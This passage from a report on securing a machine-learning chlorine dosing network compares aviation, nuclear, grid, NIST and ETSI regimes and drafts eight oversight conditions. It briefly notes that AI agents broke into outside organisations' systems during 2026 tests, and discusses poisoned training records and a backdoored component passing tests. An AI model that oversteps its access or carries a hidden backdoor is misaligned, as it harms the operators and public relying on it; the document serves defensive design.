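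|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (FAA) | Three conditions, nearly the same for every design | Tests on a prototype aircraft. Airlines then check their own networks. | The FAA | An application for the changed design, and procedures that preserve the safeguards |
| US nuclear plants (NRC) | A template for the plan and a catalogue of controls | Inspections of the plant's own assets and barriers | The NRC approves the plan, and the licensee evaluates modifications | The licensee's own evaluation, or a licence amendment if the plan would become less effective |
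| North American grid (NERC) | The same standards for every operator | Audits, mostly of records | The operator, subject to later audit | An updated baseline within 30 days |
| Industrial control (IEC 62443) | Product requirements, graded by security level | How the owner has divided the site into zones and used each product's features | A certifier for the product, and the owner for the level each zone needs | New evidence, because a product certificate covers one version |
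| Common Criteria (EUCC) | Protection profiles for a class of product | None. The certification report lists assumptions about the surroundings. | A certification body | An impact analysis, then re-evaluation if the change is major |
| Cryptographic modules (FIPS 140-3) | Assertions, each with its own test | None | The US and Canadian governments | A short or full review, depending on the change |
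| Machine learning in aircraft (EASA) | Objectives in a guidance paper | Tests of the complete system | EASA | A controlled change process away from the aircraft |
| Medical devices (FDA) | The format of a change control plan | Only what the plan requires | The FDA | Nothing new if the change follows the plan, otherwise a new submission |
| Road vehicles (UN) | A list of threats, and duties for managing updates | Tests of a sample vehicle | The approval authority, though the carmaker judges which updates to bring to it | An application if the update affects the approval |
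| Infrastructure AI (EU AI Act) | Five kinds of attack to address | None by an outside body | The provider | A new self-assessment if the change is substantial and the provider did not plan it |

The FAA's three conditions are short enough to fit almost any aircraft, but they mean little until the applicant and the agency agree on what counts as evidence of compliance. The cryptographic programme avoids that delay by pairing each statement with a test. A set of conditions for the dosing network could combine the two approaches and add the FDA's practice of agreeing on future changes at the start. It could also follow IEC 62443 in separating what a supplier proves once from what each site works out for itself.

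### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for computer systems. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. NIST is writing overlays for several kinds of AI, including "predictive AI", which would cover the dosing network. It describes the overlays as an optional starting point.

The work is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft when the agency updated it on 20 October 2026. In that update, NIST announced a new name, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write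 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The two uses of predictive AI in the January outline are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and issues work orders, and its owner later updates it with records of the maintenance the equipment needed. This model is fairly close to the dosing network, which also reads sensors and learns from plant records.

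None of the outline's 11 full control entries changes what the control requires. Ten only explain how the control applies to AI. The eleventh, on vulnerability scanning, also specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses.

Some of the explanations are still useful. The entry on baselines includes the files that configure a model, which would help grid operators who are unsure whether to record a network's parameters. The entry on impact analysis warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour. But the controls that matter most for dosing, including provenance, input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures, appear only as names in a list of candidates. One candidate would restrict inputs to "trusted sources and approved formats", but false readings produced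 with the hose would meet both criteria.

NIST also assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has applied the standard controls for a system of moderate impact. A large waterworks might rate its dosing system higher, and a small one might have no programme. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption.

### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is also planning a profile, a guide that applies its general framework for AI risks to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) write in *Concept Note* that the profile should help operators choose risk management practices and then state their requirements in terms that developers can act on. Their examples include plant monitoring systems that resist manipulated inputs and detect when conditions leave the model's verified range, and robots with fail-safe controllers that use fixed rules, similar to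 the limiter at the water works.

These are good aims, but the note contains no requirements. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated in April 2026, offers only the note and an invitation to join a discussion group. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is also revising the framework the profile is based on, which may therefore change while the profile is being written.

A separate profile on AI and cybersecurity is further along. NIST has published a draft, and it held working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, but the *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

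### ETSI's finished standard

ETSI adopted *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from British and US cybersecurity agencies and a code of practice from the UK government.

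The standard has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. In the invented case, the supplier would be the developer, and the works would be both the operator and a data custodian. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
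|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | Record where public training data came from | Record the sources of other training data |
| Model files | Release hashes so that others can verify the files | – |
| Access | Give the AI only the permissions its function needs | – |
| Testing | Test for security before release, and test again before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Recovery | Write, test and maintain a recovery plan | Ensure that the operator can restore a known good state |
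| Updates | Tell users before updating a model | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again |
| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for signs of drift, poisoning or intrusion |

The dosing network learns from the plant's own records, so its supplier is mostly subject to the weaker wording on data origin. The wording on updates is less of a problem than it looks because another provision requires a security test for every model a developer releases, which on a strict reading includes each quarterly version.

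The standard is general enough to use in any sector, which makes it less useful to an assessor at a plant. It requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but it doesn't specify how strong an attack or how large a failure the systems must withstand. Its provisions don't cover sensors or physical equipment. An assessor would also need TS 104 216, a companion document on assessing conformity that ETSI refers to. The sector-specific report that ETSI announced with the standard covers generative AI, including subjects such as deepfakes and copyright.

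As of late 2026, ETSI has finished a reusable set of requirements for AI in general, and NIST has started work on material that is closer to industrial plants. Neither has finished a set for learned components in critical infrastructure.

### Illustration: eight conditions for the dosing network

The following draft is an illustration for the invented water works, and no authority has adopted it. The works fills in each "stated" value, and the authority accepts it before approval.

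1. **Origin.** For each version of the network, the supplier must record the training data, code, settings and starting model that produced it. The record must name the instrument behind each reading. The supplier must be able to leave out any instrument's readings, or any period, and retrain.
2. **Delivery.** The component must reject a parameter file unless both the supplier and the works have signed it.
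3. **Inputs.** The works must compare the readings that determine the dose with measurements from a separate point. If they differ by more than a stated amount for longer than a stated time, the plant must switch to conventional dosing.
4. **Output.** Equipment without learned parts must keep the dose between a stated minimum and maximum. It must also switch the plant to conventional dosing if an independent instrument finds too little or too much chlorine in the treated water.
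5. **Reach.** The network's computer may read the listed sensors and approved parameter files, and may write a proposed dose and its own log. Every other action must fail, including any attempt to open a connection outside the plant.
6. **Monitoring.** The works must log every input, proposed dose and version number, and must compare the forecasts with measured chlorine demand every week. It must stop using the network if the average error exceeds a stated limit.
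7. **Rollback.** The works must be able to return to the last approved version, or to conventional dosing, within a stated time and without the supplier's help.
8. **Re-approval.** A retrained version may enter service without a new application if its purpose, inputs and training method are the same and it passes the tests agreed at approval. For any other change, the authority must decide again on the conditions that the change affects.

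The next table gives the evidence for each condition and divides the work between the supplier and the site.

| Condition | Evidence | Reusable elsewhere | To redo on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The assessor traces 20 random training records to their instruments. The supplier leaves out one instrument and retrains. | The supplier's record-keeping and training procedure | The list of instruments and of people who can reach them |
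| Delivery | The tester submits an unsigned file, an altered file and a file that only the supplier has signed. | The signature check and the test files | Who at the works holds the signing key |
| Inputs | The tester runs clean water past the sensors and times the response. | The wording and the method of the trial | The second measuring point, the permitted difference and the trial itself |
| Output | The tester replaces the proposed dose with zero, then with the highest possible value. | The design of the limiter and the test | The minimum, the maximum, the chlorine range and the response time |
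| Reach | The tester attempts forbidden writes and connections from the network's computer. | The list of permitted actions and the test script | A run of the script on the network as built |
| Monitoring | The assessor traces a past dose to its inputs and version, and checks one week's error calculation. | The log format and the calculation | The error limit and the instrument that measures demand |
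| Rollback | Staff carry out a timed drill, including one at night. | The written procedure | The drill |
| Re-approval | The supplier compares each new version with the original and the previous one. | The triggers and the format of the comparison | The test data and pass marks |

#### Filling in the blanks

The response time under the output condition can come from a simple rule. Measure all times from the moment the network proposes too small a dose. The plant has to respond before the first under-treated water leaves the works:

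travel time to the instrument + detection time + switching time < travel time to the outlet

Suppose the treated water takes 10 minutes to reach the chlorine instrument and 40 minutes to reach the outlet. The instrument takes a reading every 5 minutes and raises the alarm after three low readings in a row, so detection takes up to 15 minutes. Switching to conventional dosing takes another 5 minutes. The total is up to 30 minutes, which leaves at least 10 to stop the outflow or add chlorine before the under-treated water reaches the outlet. The rule can be reused at other plants, but the travel, detection and switching times depend on the plant.

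Conventional dosing must not depend on the sensors that the intruder has manipulated. If it also sets the dose from the turbidity of the incoming water, the hose will make that dose wrong too. It should set the dose from the chlorine level measured after dosing, or use a generous fixed dose until staff have checked the sensors.

The input condition needs a time limit because of false alarms. CISA warns that errors in AI alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. A check every five minutes with a 1% false alarm rate would switch the plant to conventional dosing almost three times a day. If the works waits for three disagreements in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one false switch in ten years. In practice the true rate would be higher, because errors often come together, as when a dirty sensor gives several bad readings in a row. The works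 can tolerate some false switches because each one mainly uses extra chemicals.

#### Limits on reach

The condition on reach follows the old principle of least privilege, which ETSI requires for AI systems. In its outline, NIST applies the principle to machines as well as people, and recommends separate identities for the services that train, run and monitor a model. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The dosing network could not do this because it only produces a number, but an intruder who took over its computer might try, and the supplier might one day replace the network with a more capable system. An assessor can test the barriers the same way in either case.

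### Quarterly retraining

At the end of each quarter, the works sends its records to the supplier and marks any period in which the input check found a disagreement. The supplier retrains the network without those periods, then compares the new version with the original and the previous one on test data that the works has kept separately.

Suppose the original version had an average error of 0.10 mg per litre, and the authority agreed to a limit of 0.12 for every later version. The authority also set a limit on large underdoses in storm records, since an average could hide them. If the new version passes, the supplier signs it. For a week, the new version proposes doses while the old one still controls the pump, and staff review the cases where their doses differ most. The works then signs the file and puts the new version into service.

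The authority does not have to act before the update, and the whole process could take about three weeks. Only the comparison of versions has to be redone for each update, since the tests of the limiter, the barriers and the rollback procedure remain valid.

ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for systems that change in this way. It argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough, and sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment. A supplier could submit its quarterly comparison through an assessment system of this kind, so an authority could notice a gradual decline across many plants.

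The draft would probably miss two attacks at this stage. An intruder who changed both measuring points consistently could still poison the training records, and a dishonest supplier could deliver a backdoored component that passes every test. In either case, the output condition would have to limit the harm.

### An urgent fix

Suppose the supplier discovers on a Friday evening that a particular pattern of readings makes the network propose far too little chlorine. Under the draft, the works stops using the network that evening and returns to conventional dosing. The network's previous version is a poor alternative because the supplier trained it on mostly the same records, so it may have the same flaw.

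The supplier can then take the usual three weeks to retrain and test. The works pays for extra chemicals in the meantime, but nobody has to approve a repair in a hurry. An attacker who falsifies readings to provoke a rushed update also gains little, because the flagged periods stay out of the training data and the tests don't change.

Retraining on examples of the attack might count as a new training method, which would require a decision from the authority. The supplier can avoid this by describing security retraining in its original application. If the flaw is in ordinary software, such as the signature check, the supplier patches it and repeats only the tests for that condition.

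This approach depends on staff who can still run the plant without the network, so the rollback condition calls for an annual drill. Someone may have to carry out a rollback at night with only one colleague. ETSI asks developers for contingency plans in case an update is impossible, but at a water works the operator needs a plan too.

Existing deadlines for mitigating vulnerabilities are much longer than one evening. Under the cybersecurity rules New York adopted for drinking water systems in 2026, a system must report a vulnerability within 48 hours of identifying it but has 120 days to begin or complete mitigation (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026, *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*). That is reasonable for replacing old equipment, but too long to leave a learned component with a known flaw in control of a pump.

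### A second plant

A second works, on another river, buys the same product. The supplier's evidence on signatures, record-keeping and permitted actions also applies there, and the works can reuse the test scripts. It still has to run the tests, because a barrier shown in the supplier's drawings may not have been installed.

The response time also has to be recalculated, because water at the second plant takes only 20 minutes to reach the outlet. With the same instrument, alarm and switch, the response would take 30 minutes, so under-treated water would leave the plant. An instrument that takes a reading every minute would reduce detection to 3 minutes and the total to 18. The plant would then pass with 2 minutes to spare, though the authority might ask for a larger margin.

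The network needs new parameters at the second plant because it learns from local records. A plant without at least a year of good records may have to wait, or the supplier may offer to adjust the first plant's parameters. This would save time, but any backdoor or poisoned data in the first network could carry over to the second. The origin condition therefore requires the supplier to name the starting model. If someone later finds tampering at the first plant, the supplier will know that the second may be affected.

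Sharing a model also affects the first water works, because the parameters may reveal how its plant operates. ETSI requires data custodians to be involved in any transfer or sharing of a model's ownership, partly because security problems can pass from one system to another. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. A supplier with records from 50 water works would be a more attractive target than any one of its customers.

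### Objections to the draft

Four of the eight conditions use the word "stated" and leave the numbers to each plant's approval, so the reusable text arguably omits the difficult part. Under that text alone, a works could comply by choosing a permitted difference of 50 turbidity units between sensors, but it would learn nothing from the comparison. Once the approval contains numbers, two assessors with a stopwatch would get much the same result. The authority also has to accept the numbers, whereas NIST's outline lets each organisation define the quality a model must reach before deployment. The rule on travel times gives the authority a reason to refuse a bad number for the response time. It has no equally good rule for the permitted difference between sensors, and would have to rely on local records and judgement.

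Box-ticking is harder to rule out. Staff might sign every new version without reading the comparison, much as operators in Pima County accepted nearly every recommended dose. A supplier could also prepare for the tests it knows about. The best defence is to require a trial of the equipment as evidence and to vary the trial, for example by using the hose without warning and at a different sensor each year. A works that has stopped maintaining its second measuring point will fail that trial, even if its paperwork is good. Independent testers would also help, although ETSI recommends them rather than requiring them. But no wording of the conditions would let a visiting tester check whether staff pay attention on an ordinary day.

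A third complaint is that written conditions go out of date faster than authorities can revise them. ETSI published its first version in April 2025, and the deadline for national adoption came 17 months later. NIST has renamed its project before producing a draft. Such delays would be a serious problem for a text that listed attack techniques, but the draft conditions mostly avoid it by specifying what must happen to the dose, the file or the connection, whatever the attacker does. Replacing the network's output with zero will be as good a test in ten years as it is now. The tests agreed for re-approval will go out of date sooner, so they belong in a separate document with an expiry date. The authority could then replace them each year without reopening the other seven conditions.

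The burden on small utilities is the most practical objection. The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027* reports that lack of money is a key complaint from the water industry, because utilities earn too little to afford costly security tools and are reluctant to raise prices. New York created a $2.5 million grant programme that offers $50,000 for an assessment and up to $100,000 for upgrades. Fifty assessments or 25 of the largest upgrades would use up the whole fund.

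New York also varies the duties by system size. The new drinking water rules apply to community systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Those that serve more than 50,000 must also monitor and log network activity and appoint someone to run the cybersecurity programme. An authority could likewise scale the draft's paperwork by size, but it should not exempt small plants from the condition on output, because poorly disinfected water is as dangerous in a village as in a city, and a village may have nobody on duty to notice.

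Reuse is the best way to reduce the cost to each works. For example, if the supplier's share of the evidence costs $200,000 and the work on site costs $10,000, a single works would have to pay $210,000, directly or through the price. If 40 works shared the supplier's evidence, each would pay $15,000. That may still be too much for the smallest works, which can avoid all eight conditions by keeping conventional dosing. But small rural works, where operators often have to estimate the dose, are among those that could benefit most from a good forecast. They could display the forecast as advice and keep the pump under conventional control, and an authority could then reasonably ask for much less evidence. This would work only if the operator had an independent chlorine reading to check the advice against.
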